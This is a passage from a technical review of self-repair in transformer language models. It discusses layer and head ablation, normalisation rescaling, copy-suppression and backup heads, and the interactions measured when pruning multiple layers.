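Gupta and colleagues ablated heads, and Patrawala and colleagues read only the next layer. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, came closer to replicating the Hydra effect at the layer level. They zeroed a whole layer's output and measured how the residual stream's support for the correct token changed at each later layer. They report the effect in OLMo-1B and in a model trained on artificial text from a grammar with nested structure, but not in one trained on artificial text without that structure.

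The proposed explanation is that nested structure places several clues to the same underlying fact in different parts of a text, and that the model learns separate paths for reading these clues during training. When one path is lost, another can still support the answer.

The score Rohweder and colleagues use makes this hard to assess. McGrath and colleagues read each sublayer's own output, but Rohweder and colleagues read the whole stream, from which the deleted layer's contribution is missing. Deleting a layer that opposes the answer therefore makes the score positive even if no later layer responds, whereas deleting one that supports the answer makes it positive only if later layers more than replace what was lost. Rohweder and colleagues then summarise each model by its highest score over all pairs of layers, which could come from a case where no later layer responded. Reading each layer's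 own contribution before and after the deletion would show whether later layers compensate.

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) ran a similar test on six tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take in a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. They skipped one layer at a time on 49 classification tasks and measured how well the model could classify after each later layer. They trained a separate decoder for every layer because the model's own output decoder worked poorly on intermediate streams.

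The models did not recover from losing the first layer. When a middle or later layer was missing, performance often dropped just after it, then rose back towards the intact model's performance in later layers, most clearly in TabPFN v2. Rezaei Balef and colleagues interpret the recovery as self-repair by layers with overlapping functions.

A drop followed by a recovery is better evidence of backup computation than an unchanged final score, because it suggests that the missing layer had been doing something. But the recovery can also happen without a backup. If every layer moves the stream a little closer to the same answer, skipping one leaves the stream further from that answer, and the later layers can make up the difference with their usual updates. Some of the drop may also be decoder error, since the decoders were trained on streams from intact models and may misread the stream just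 after the missing layer.

A further experiment supports the idea of repeated steps. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained three small models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer six times. The model that repeated its layer performed almost as well as the six-layer model, with about 20 per cent of the parameters, while the model that used its layer once did clearly worse. The task needed several steps of computation but not a different set of weights for each. This is evidence more of wasted parameters than of wasted depth, and it may not extend to language models, which tolerate swapped layers much better than these models do.

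## Studies of the heads and neurons that compensate

A component that offsets the loss of an earlier one may be a backup that switches on only after damage, or it may be following the same rule it follows when the model is intact. The Chinchilla readings could not show which, because they covered whole sublayers, which contain dozens of heads or thousands of neurons whose changes partly cancel. Other researchers have studied single heads and neurons, whose responses they can sometimes trace to the weights.

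### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues had used only factual prompts, so Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens on the mixed text that models are trained on. They ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of the Pile, resample-ablated one attention head at a time, and calculated the self-repair for each head.

Many heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, especially in later layers. Because most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda also averaged self-repair over the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. This measures repair of the head's function rather than of noise.

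The repair was partial, since ablating a head still left a small but noticeable loss on average. It also varied by token. In Pythia-410M, later components offset almost none of a head's loss on some tokens and overcompensated on others, so ablating a useful head sometimes improved the prediction. For one head with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the loss from ablation. Ablating single heads gave no cleaner results than ablating larger components, though Rushing and Nanda had hoped it would. They reject any rule that later components restore a fixed share, such as 70 per cent, of a late head's direct effect, so the 70 per cent from Chinchilla is best read as an average over one kind of prompt.

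If training had fitted a backup to one particular head, the backup would probably track that head's contribution more closely than this. That is some evidence against dedicated backups, though a crude dedicated backup could also be erratic.

One result suggested that compensation can occur without any later head or neuron. Pythia-1B runs the attention and MLP sublayers of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads in its last layer. Ablating those heads still reduced performance by less than their direct effects would imply.

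### Repair by the final normalisation

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, S. If r is the final stream and w is the row of the output matrix for the correct token, then

logit = (w · r) / S

Suppose an ablation changes the head's output by Δz and the size of the stream to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (w · r + w · Δz) / S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE = (w · Δz) / S is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

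Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, which simplifies to

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE)

The repair is positive whenever the stream shrinks and the remaining logit is positive. Because the remaining logit is usually much larger than one head's direct effect, a slight shrinkage can restore much of the head's lost effect. If the logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, ablating the head leaves 9.5 before rescaling. With S/S′ at 1.02, the logit becomes 9.69, which restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5. If the stream shrinks by 5 per cent, the logit is 9.5/0.95 = 10, and the head appears to have no effect.

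A shrinkage of that size is realistic. Rushing and Nanda saw the stream shrink by about 5 per cent after ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Heads tend to write in directions that the stream already points in, so removing a head's output usually shortens the stream. For another head in that model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the stream shrank 91 per cent of the time after resample ablation, 99 per cent after mean ablation and every time after zero ablation. Deleting a layer is a form of zero ablation, so this kind of repair should be a particular concern in layer-deletion experiments.

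Rushing and Nanda warn that the 30 per cent figure given earlier for this repair is rough. It is a share of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. For each token, they divided the repair by the direct effect and capped the result between 0 and 100 per cent, then averaged over the top 2 per cent of tokens. Without these steps, a few extreme ratios would dominate the average. Because of the cap, the same figure could mean that the repair exceeds the head's whole direct effect in about 30 per cent of cases. Their discussion also calls the figure a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and later changes restore 0.6, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation's share is 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the repair.

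Rescaling also does much less to restore the model's choice of token than to restore the logit. It multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Suppose a rival token in the example above has a logit of 8 and the head does not affect it. The ablation cuts the correct token's lead from 2 to 1.5, and a factor of 1.02 raises it to 1.53. Rescaling therefore recovers 6 per cent of the lost lead, compared with 38 per cent of the drop in the correct token's logit. This repair will look larger in studies that measure a single logit than in studies that measure the margin between two tokens.

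### Neurons that stop erasing

In Chinchilla, many late MLPs lowered the answer's logit and did so less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In their simple example, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one that responds to it adds −0.7x. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the self-repair is 0.7x, the same pattern as in network 3 of the earlier example. This depends on the later component responding to the earlier one's output. If a third component caused both contributions, the −0.7x would remain after the ablation and the logit would fall by the full x.

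To see which parts of an MLP compensate for a lost head, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that MLP repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution rose the most. Before the ablation, this neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and afterward it lowered it less. Yet the MLP as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only a sublayer's total effect will miss the neurons that lower it.

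A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But these neurons varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Roughly 40 per cent of the neurons in a layer also shifted by small amounts that mostly cancelled out, so a handful of erasing neurons is only part of what happens in the MLP.

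### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Anti-erasure describes a neuron's effect on the answer but doesn't explain why the neuron opposes it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) works out one case in detail, that of L10H7, which is attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero). This head lowers the probability of words that the model is about to repeat.

Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head L10H7 matches this prediction to the "love" already in the text, attends to it, and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

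McDougall and colleagues tested both the weights that determine where the attention head attends and the weights that determine what it outputs. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head's input predicted a token, its attention matched that same token best. For 84.7 per cent, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. These tests used idealised inputs, so the researchers also removed everything the head does on real web text except these two operations. The remaining operations reproduced 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence.

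This mechanism leads to self-repair because L10H7 has less to suppress when an ablation removes the component that was predicting a repeat. In the name-completion task, three primary heads copy the right name from earlier in the sentence, and L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer, L11H10, suppress it. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the primary heads, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39 per cent of the repair by later heads.

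The suppressing heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 weakens the prediction of a token before it reaches L11H10, so L11H10 suppresses that token less. Ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress the token more, which replaces part of the lost suppression. The evidence for the size of this effect is mixed. Cutting L10H7's indirect influence raised the model's loss about twice as much when the cut included its influence on L11H10, but the KL divergence was nearly the same either way.

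L11H10 thus follows the same rule when it counteracts the primary heads and when it backs up L10H7, so a head can take over another's work without being a dedicated backup.

Most of the other 61 per cent of the repair must come from a different mechanism. Some later heads do little to promote the name in the intact model but start promoting it after the ablation. These backup heads raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, and they attend to a name less when the primary heads are copying it. Without the primary heads, they attend to the name more and so raise its logit. To find out what the backup heads respond to, McDougall and colleagues split the primary heads' output into the part that directly promotes the name and the rest. Removing only the first part from the backup heads' input made little difference to most of them, so those heads must be responding to something else in the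 output.

McDougall and colleagues do not know why training produces suppressing heads. One of their theories is that the heads prevent overconfidence, since removing L10H7's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Another is that they correct naive copying by earlier layers. Under either theory, the heads are useful in an undamaged model, so their ability to compensate for damage is probably a by-product. Copy suppression does not require dropout, because the researchers found a weaker form of it in Pythia models trained without dropout. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), a reproducibility study, extends the work on copy suppression to prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Its results suggest that the heads favouring the learned fact suppress copying in general, not just copying of the false statement.

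### Iterative inference

The backup heads need a separate explanation because they do more after an ablation, whereas the suppressing heads do less. Rushing and Nanda suggest the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a current guess at the next token and many layers act to reduce its error. If one head fails to make a correction, the error remains for a later head to correct. One possible mechanism is the earlier example, in which a head clears a mark once its task is done.

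In iterative inference, unlike in ensemble averaging, the remaining layers make larger corrections after a layer is removed, because more error remains.

To test the idea, Rushing and Nanda took a head's output, added it to the stream that the same head reads, and ran the model again. If the output includes a signal that the task is done, the head should now contribute less. One head in GPT-2 Medium, which they call self-repressing, behaved this way, and its contribution fell in proportion to how much of its output they added back. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture. This weakens the evidence, since almost any head will respond one way or the other to an unusual input. The backup name heads provide better support, because they also copy names on ordinary text in an undamaged model.

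Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. One anecdotal observation is that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, do not seem to undergo self-repair, and neither do heads that attend to the previous token. This is possibly because the model needs these operations on nearly every text and so has heads dedicated to them. Other tasks use circuits in which one head prepares input for another, and repeating such a circuit across many layers would take up much of the model's capacity.

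If the hypothesis holds for only some computations, deleting a layer should do little harm when later layers can make the same corrections, and more harm when the layer performs a specialised step. The sharp losses in arithmetic after certain deletions would fit this, though there are other possible explanations.

### Varying the strength of the signal

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of an earlier signal and measured later components at each strength to see whether those components respond like a switch or in proportion to the signal.

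The researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs it judged correctly and measured its verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "True" and "true") minus that of the wrong answer's.

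A surprisingly small part of each model carried much of the verdict. In Llama, giving one neuron the activation it has on the partner statement removed 52.7 per cent of the margin. In each of the other models, a pair of neurons removed 54 to 57 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core, and set their activation to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2

where a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the average of the two. The dose λ measures the strength of the signal. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its partner's, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway and no longer distinguishes the two statements.

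At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component supported the verdict. They gave the component the value it would take on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the same dose, and recorded the fall in the margin, E(λ). E(λ) is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Because E is a total effect, it includes the component's influence through later parts of the model, which direct effects miss. The components were single neurons or other fixed vectors that heads and MLPs write, which the researchers call directions.

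They propose that E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core's signal is absent, and γ measures how strongly it responds to that signal. They call a component a counterweight if its γ is negative and a relay if its γ is positive, meaning that it passes the signal on.

Take an invented component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| Dose λ | Core signal | E(λ) | Effect on the verdict |
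|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −1.0 | Opposes it |
| 0 | Absent | 0.5 | Supports it |
| −1 | Reversed | 2.0 | Supports it more |

The component follows one rule throughout, but an experimenter who compared only the first two rows would see it go from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might conclude that the damage had switched it on. Of the total rise of 1.5, 1.0 is lost opposition and 0.5 is new support. At λ = 0.5 the line predicts −0.25, while a switch that activates only when the signal is almost gone would still give −1.0.

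The formula also shows why ordinary ablation is hard to interpret. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero would not remove the signal in either case. It amounts to a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which makes the signal stronger than normal.

### How well the line fits

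Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each of 81 directions that the core could influence. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the model at 0.5 and −0.5 and compared the results with the predictions. The median error was 9 per cent of each direction's range of response, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. True and false statements needed separate values of *own*. Using a single value for both made the predictions for Mistral less accurate than using each direction's average.

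The line is an approximation. For the Gemma neuron that Ahmad and colleagues use as their main example, one held-out measurement differed from the prediction by 18 standard errors, though this was only 7 per cent of the neuron's range. Responses also levelled off beyond λ = −1, so they claim the law only between −1 and 1. They acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit as well.

Each held-out value is an average over several hundred pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the averages could still fall close to a straight line. Plotting the response for individual pairs would show whether this happens.

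The weights provide separate evidence that the connection exists before any intervention. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But alignment predicted the size of a direction's effect in the intact model about as well, so it does not specifically predict the response to damage.

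Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final normalisation could explain their results. For three counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response, and often its effect was in the opposite direction. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't change the contribution's sign. This result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30 per cent, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas changing the core's dose replaces one activation with another and need not shrink it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletions.

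### Whether one explanation covers self-repair

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one explanation, which is that the intact model already responds to the earlier signal. Their own caveat about normalisation makes this hard to accept for ordinary ablations, where rescaling contributes some repair without any counterweight.

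The evidence is also narrow. It comes mainly from one task, measured at a single token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They counted 6,310 such directions in Qwen, but only 16 of the fitted lines come from that model. Directions without a readable meaning might behave differently, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this selection.

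The directions they studied also restored only a small part of the verdict. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, they restored 6 to 11 per cent of the margin that the intervention removed. The share was 11 to 27 per cent in the versions without instruction tuning, so pretraining had already produced the response. Other components may restore more, but they would need to be tested separately.

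A negative slope also does not show that a component opposes the answer in the intact model. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has a fitted own of 0.095 and γ of −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 at λ = 1 and 0.095 when the core's signal is absent. It behaves like the backup in the proportional version of network 2 from the earlier example. Ahmad and colleagues still count it as a counterweight, because their definition covers both components that stop opposing the answer and components that start supporting it.

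This helps reconcile the conflicting accounts of GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of its heads and found that seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. They take this to mean that the reported backup is a response already active in the intact model. But a head whose own and γ cancel at λ = 1 would also look dormant before an ablation and active after it, which is how McDougall and colleagues, among others, describe the backup heads. Both descriptions can fit such a head if its response is gradual. The three heads that did not follow the line still need an explanation.

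The results are therefore better evidence against a reserve that stays off until something breaks than against backup computation in general. A component can replace lost work by following its usual rule. The shape of its response can't show whether training selected it for that purpose.

### From single neurons to whole layers

Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons, while deleting a layer removes every head and neuron in it. The size of the change would differ for each head and neuron, could vary from text to text, and could fall outside the range where the linear relationship holds. The deletion would also remove any components in the layer that had been counteracting still earlier signals.

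The responses to separate neurons may not add up either. When Ahmad and colleagues changed both of Mistral's core neurons together, the average response of the directions that opposed the verdict was larger than the sum of their responses to each neuron alone, at least at the two lowest doses compared. Lines fitted to one neuron at a time would have underestimated this combined response.

Their experiments also leave out much of the network. The core neurons were in layers 18 to 33, all past the halfway point of their models, so the results provide little evidence about the early and middle layers that deletion studies often remove. The scaling experiment by Patrawala and colleagues covered more of the network but did not measure effects on the answer.

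A closer test would reduce a whole layer's contribution from normal strength to zero in small steps on individual prompts, and measure how much each later sublayer supports the answer at each step. If the layer is idle, the later sublayers would barely change. If they switch on to compensate, their support would rise suddenly at some step, whereas a gradual response would begin with the first small reduction. Their support at the layer's normal strength would show whether they had been opposing the answer or contributing nothing.

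## Experiments that remove several layers or components together

Deleting one layer can't expose its backup, because the backup is still in place. Deleting both can. Let Δ(A) be the rise in loss from deleting layer A, and Δ(A and B) the rise from deleting A and B together. Their interaction is

I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

If both layers are idle, deleting them together barely raises the loss, and the interaction (the joint increase minus the two separate increases) is near zero. If each layer can substitute for the other, deleting either one raises the loss a little, but deleting both raises it a lot. Suppose deleting A or B alone raises the loss by 0.05, and deleting both raises it by 0.9. The interaction is then 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8. Deleting B raises the loss by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.85 once A is gone, so the interaction is also how much B's importance rises when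 A is removed.

Interactions can also be negative, meaning that deleting two layers together does less damage than the sum of deleting each alone. If layer A only prepares layer B's input, deleting either layer or both loses the same work. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions among the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a date range with a later year. Four of the six pairs had negative interactions, as expected when one layer feeds another. But MLPs 1 and 2 had a positive interaction. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit margin by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. One layer can feed another and also overlap with it, so a negative interaction doesn't rule out some overlap.

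Either a backup or a counterweight can produce a positive interaction. In the three invented networks from the start of the report, if damage is measured as the drop in the answer's logit, the interaction is 0 in network 1 and 0.8 in networks 2 and 3. We can distinguish networks 2 and 3 by deleting B alone, which leaves the logit unchanged in network 2 and raises it by 0.8 in network 3.

### Damage that compounds without a backup

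Deleting two layers together can also do more damage than the sum of deleting each alone, even when neither layer backs up the other. A later layer may still work on the unfamiliar input that one deletion causes, but fail when a second deletion shifts that input further in the same direction.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* that, for small errors in the residual stream, the KL divergence between the intact and altered predictions grows with the square of the error. The rise in loss should follow roughly the same rule. Suppose deleting A and deleting B each cause the same error, which raises the loss by 0.05. Deleting both then doubles the error and raises the loss by four times as much, 0.2. The interaction is 0.1, although no layer has taken over another's work. A joint rise of 0.9 is too large for this rule, but the rule fails for large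 errors, and the loss can rise far more when a model breaks down completely.

Measuring interactions in logits avoids the squaring, because direct effects on a logit add up if the final normalisation stays fixed. Unfamiliar inputs are still a problem.

### How many layers a model can lose

Engineers who prune models usually remove many layers at once. Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for this work.

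Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed one block of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the stream entering layer l with the stream entering layer l + n, using the angular distance

d = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity)

and removed the block with the smallest distance. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the streams before and after the layer. They removed the layers with the lowest scores, whether or not these were neighbours.

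Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as they removed larger blocks of layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came once they had removed 45 to 55 per cent of the layers from Llama-2 models, 35 per cent from Mistral 7B, 25 per cent from Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20 per cent from Qwen models. Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, which kept 85 to 92 per cent of their average score on 13 benchmarks.

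Those scores hide a good deal of damage. Men and colleagues also pruned a copy of Llama-2-7B whose weights they had stored at lower precision:

| Layers removed (of 32) | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 1 | 8.37 | 42.88 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.17 |
| 8 | 22.29 | 41.68 |
| 9 | 40.78 | 43.35 |

Perplexity rose fivefold while the exam score did not change. The loss added by each removal also grew, from about 0.04 for the first layer to about 0.60 for the ninth. This growth may reflect an interaction between the layers, but Men and colleagues removed the least influential layers first, so the ninth might have added more loss even if removed alone. The interaction can't be calculated without measuring the effect of removing only that layer.

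Scores fell much further on tasks that require written answers. On XSum, a news summarisation test, the ordinary Llama-2-7B's score fell from 19.4 to 0.67 after it lost nine layers, while the 13-billion-parameter version's fell only from 23.5 to 17.6 after it lost about a quarter of its layers. Summarisation mostly survived when Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers, so the collapse may come from damage that compounds as more layers are removed, although the two studies used different models.

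In Llama-2-70B, Gromov and colleagues found that scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell with any amount of pruning. MMLU scores held steady at first as layers were removed, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so answer length alone did not cause the decline in mathematics. The researchers suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. More broadly, they say that either training fails to make proper use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge.

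### What fine-tuning restores

Gromov and colleagues followed pruning with a brief round of fine-tuning, called healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Healing allowed slightly more layers to be removed before MMLU accuracy collapsed. It helped next-token prediction much more. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily through that point, even though MMLU accuracy still collapsed there.

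They also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring any distances. The pruned models performed badly before healing, but afterwards they did almost as well as models pruned by distance. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch where the block used to be and does not teach the model new knowledge. The small amount of healing data supports this interpretation, since 328 million tokens is less than 0.02 per cent of the two trillion that Llama-2 models were trained on.

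Recovery after fine-tuning shows that a shallower network close to the original can do the task. This supports the claim that fewer layers would have been enough, but it doesn't show that the deleted layers were idle. Fine-tuning changes the remaining layers, which can learn to do some of the missing work. Recovery could therefore look the same if the deleted layers had done real work and fine-tuning had strengthened their backups.

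A failure to recover is ambiguous too. A few hundred million tokens of general web text may contain too little mathematics to restore arithmetic, even if a shallower network could learn it. Gains from extra training can also be mistaken for recovery, and giving the intact model the same fine-tuning would help separate the two.

Men and colleagues put small MLPs in place of the deleted layers in Llama-2-7B and retrained the model. This recovered about 30 per cent of the lost average score, but the XSum score rose only from 0.67 to 4.89. Even a full recovery would have been weak evidence about whether the model needed some computation there, because the new MLPs partly replaced the old layers.

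Later work has narrowed the claim that healing makes the choice of layers unimportant. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares choosing which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B by a task-based measure with choosing them by cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, the two methods gave similar results when 25 per cent of the layers were removed, but the task-based method was consistently better at 50 per cent. The fine-tuning data came from the training questions of the same benchmarks, so some of the recovery may reflect training on similar questions. On tasks that require generated answers, Shrestha and colleagues report a persistent gap between pruned and intact models.

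### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The joint-removal test is easiest to interpret when researchers already know which components perform a task. The best-known case is a name-completion task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary".

Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name. The three primary heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues called these three heads "name movers" and the eight backups "backup name movers."

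Gong and colleagues found that ablating the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Their method, conditional co-ablation, turns this kind of interaction into a way of searching for backups. It ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once in a model that has already lost a chosen primary set, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

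score(u) = E(effect of u after removing the primary set) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

Here an effect is a change in the logits of all tokens, and E is the variance of that change across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't count toward E.

Gong and colleagues then tested how well different rankings identified the eight documented backup heads among 141 candidates. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

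| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the standard attribution scores for the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after the primary heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Only four of the eight top-ranked heads are documented backups. The labels also favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by how heads changed after the primary heads were removed.

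General damage does not explain the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Rescaling does not explain the result either, because the AUC for the primary heads rose when the final and intermediate normalisations were held at their scale in the intact model, reaching 0.983.

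The positive interaction here reflects a demonstrated takeover by the backup heads. Removing the primary heads raised the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups to the name margin from 0.57 to 1.68. Preventing this increase by holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits. Holding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random figure varied widely.

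Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads along with either the recovered heads or the documented backups, and compared the results. The two output distributions were fairly close, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 when random heads were removed instead of the recovered ones. But the name margins differed by 0.99 logits, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads, so the method finds a set of heads that overlaps in function with the documented backups but doesn't reproduce their full effect.

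These backups were already partly active before any ablation, contributing 0.57 as a group. Their response grew as more primary heads were removed, which fits the gradual rule proposed by Ahmad and colleagues better than a single switch. A ranking based only on how strongly each head's activity correlated with that of the primary heads in the intact model reached an AUC of 0.93. Measurements of the intact model can therefore give strong hints about backups that are already partly active.

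The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of circuit, the average rank correlation between a head's score and how much it contributed to the repair was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads chosen by the method completed a circuit for repeating earlier text better than random heads did, but they did better than those chosen by a simpler method that picked similar heads in only five of the eight.

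### Interactions between whole layers

Su and colleagues ran the interaction test on whole layers. They divided each of four models into groups of two adjacent layers and deleted every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. Counting versions with and without a repair step, this produced about 53,000 pruned models. They then used the formula above to calculate the interaction between every pair of groups.

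Between three and five groups in each model were critical, meaning that deleting any one of them more than doubled perplexity. These were usually the earliest groups. Pairs of critical groups had large negative interactions, because once deleting one group has broken the model, deleting the other does little further damage.

Among the remaining groups, the interaction was positive for nearby pairs and weakened with distance. It fell to about a third of its size over 2.9 layers in Gemma-3-4B and 6.4 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers. Layers that each look dispensable alone therefore often can't be removed together without harm. Removing the four groups that did the least damage individually gave a perplexity 33 per cent above that of the best possible choice in Qwen3-1.7B and 581 per cent above it in Gemma-3-4B, because the least damaging groups tend to be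 neighbours.

In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed a single block of consecutive layers. Su and colleagues found that when four or more groups of layers had to go, the best choice always split them into two or three separate runs. Removing the best single block instead gave 18 to 588 per cent higher perplexity. The block size at which an unhealed model collapses is therefore a poor guide to how many layers it could lose if they didn't have to be consecutive.

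Even the best choice did considerable damage, however. The table gives the perplexity after removing eight layers:

| Model | Intact | Best eight removed | Best eight removed, with linear repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers) | 26.5 | 73.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 32.0 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13.7 | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (40 layers) | 15.0 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

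Removing paired layers from Llama-3.1-8B changed perplexity noticeably in every combination tested. If a quarter of the model's layers were idle, removing some set of eight should have left perplexity almost unchanged.

The last column uses a repair that needs no further training. For each run of deleted layers, a least-squares fit finds the matrix that best reproduces the stream after the run from the output of the last MLP before it. The matrix is then merged into that MLP's existing weights, so the model gains no parameters. This repair removed roughly half of the rise in loss in all four models. A single matrix per run could therefore replace part of what the deleted layers did, which is evidence that they used more depth than that part of their work needed.

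The repair also changed which layers were best to remove. One matrix can compensate for the loss of a whole run of consecutive layers, so the best choice became one or two such runs. Ranking layers by how much removing each one harms the unrepaired model does not identify this choice.

It is harder to tell whether the positive interactions come from backups. They persisted when Su and colleagues replaced each deleted layer's contribution with its average instead of zero, so the loss of a constant signal does not explain them. Su and colleagues conclude that the interactions come from lost computation. But if two neighbouring layers both do useful work, losing both could push the residual stream further in the same direction, even if neither layer covers for the other.

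Compounding errors could plausibly account for interactions of the observed size. At the largest number of deletions, the joint damage differed from the sum of the damage from single deletions by an average of 25 to 66 per cent of the joint damage, depending on the model. Under the square rule, six deletions that produce identical errors would together do six times the sum of their separate damage, a difference of 83 per cent of the joint damage. For four deletions, the largest number in Qwen3-14B, the difference would be 75 per cent. The rule is only approximate for damage this large.

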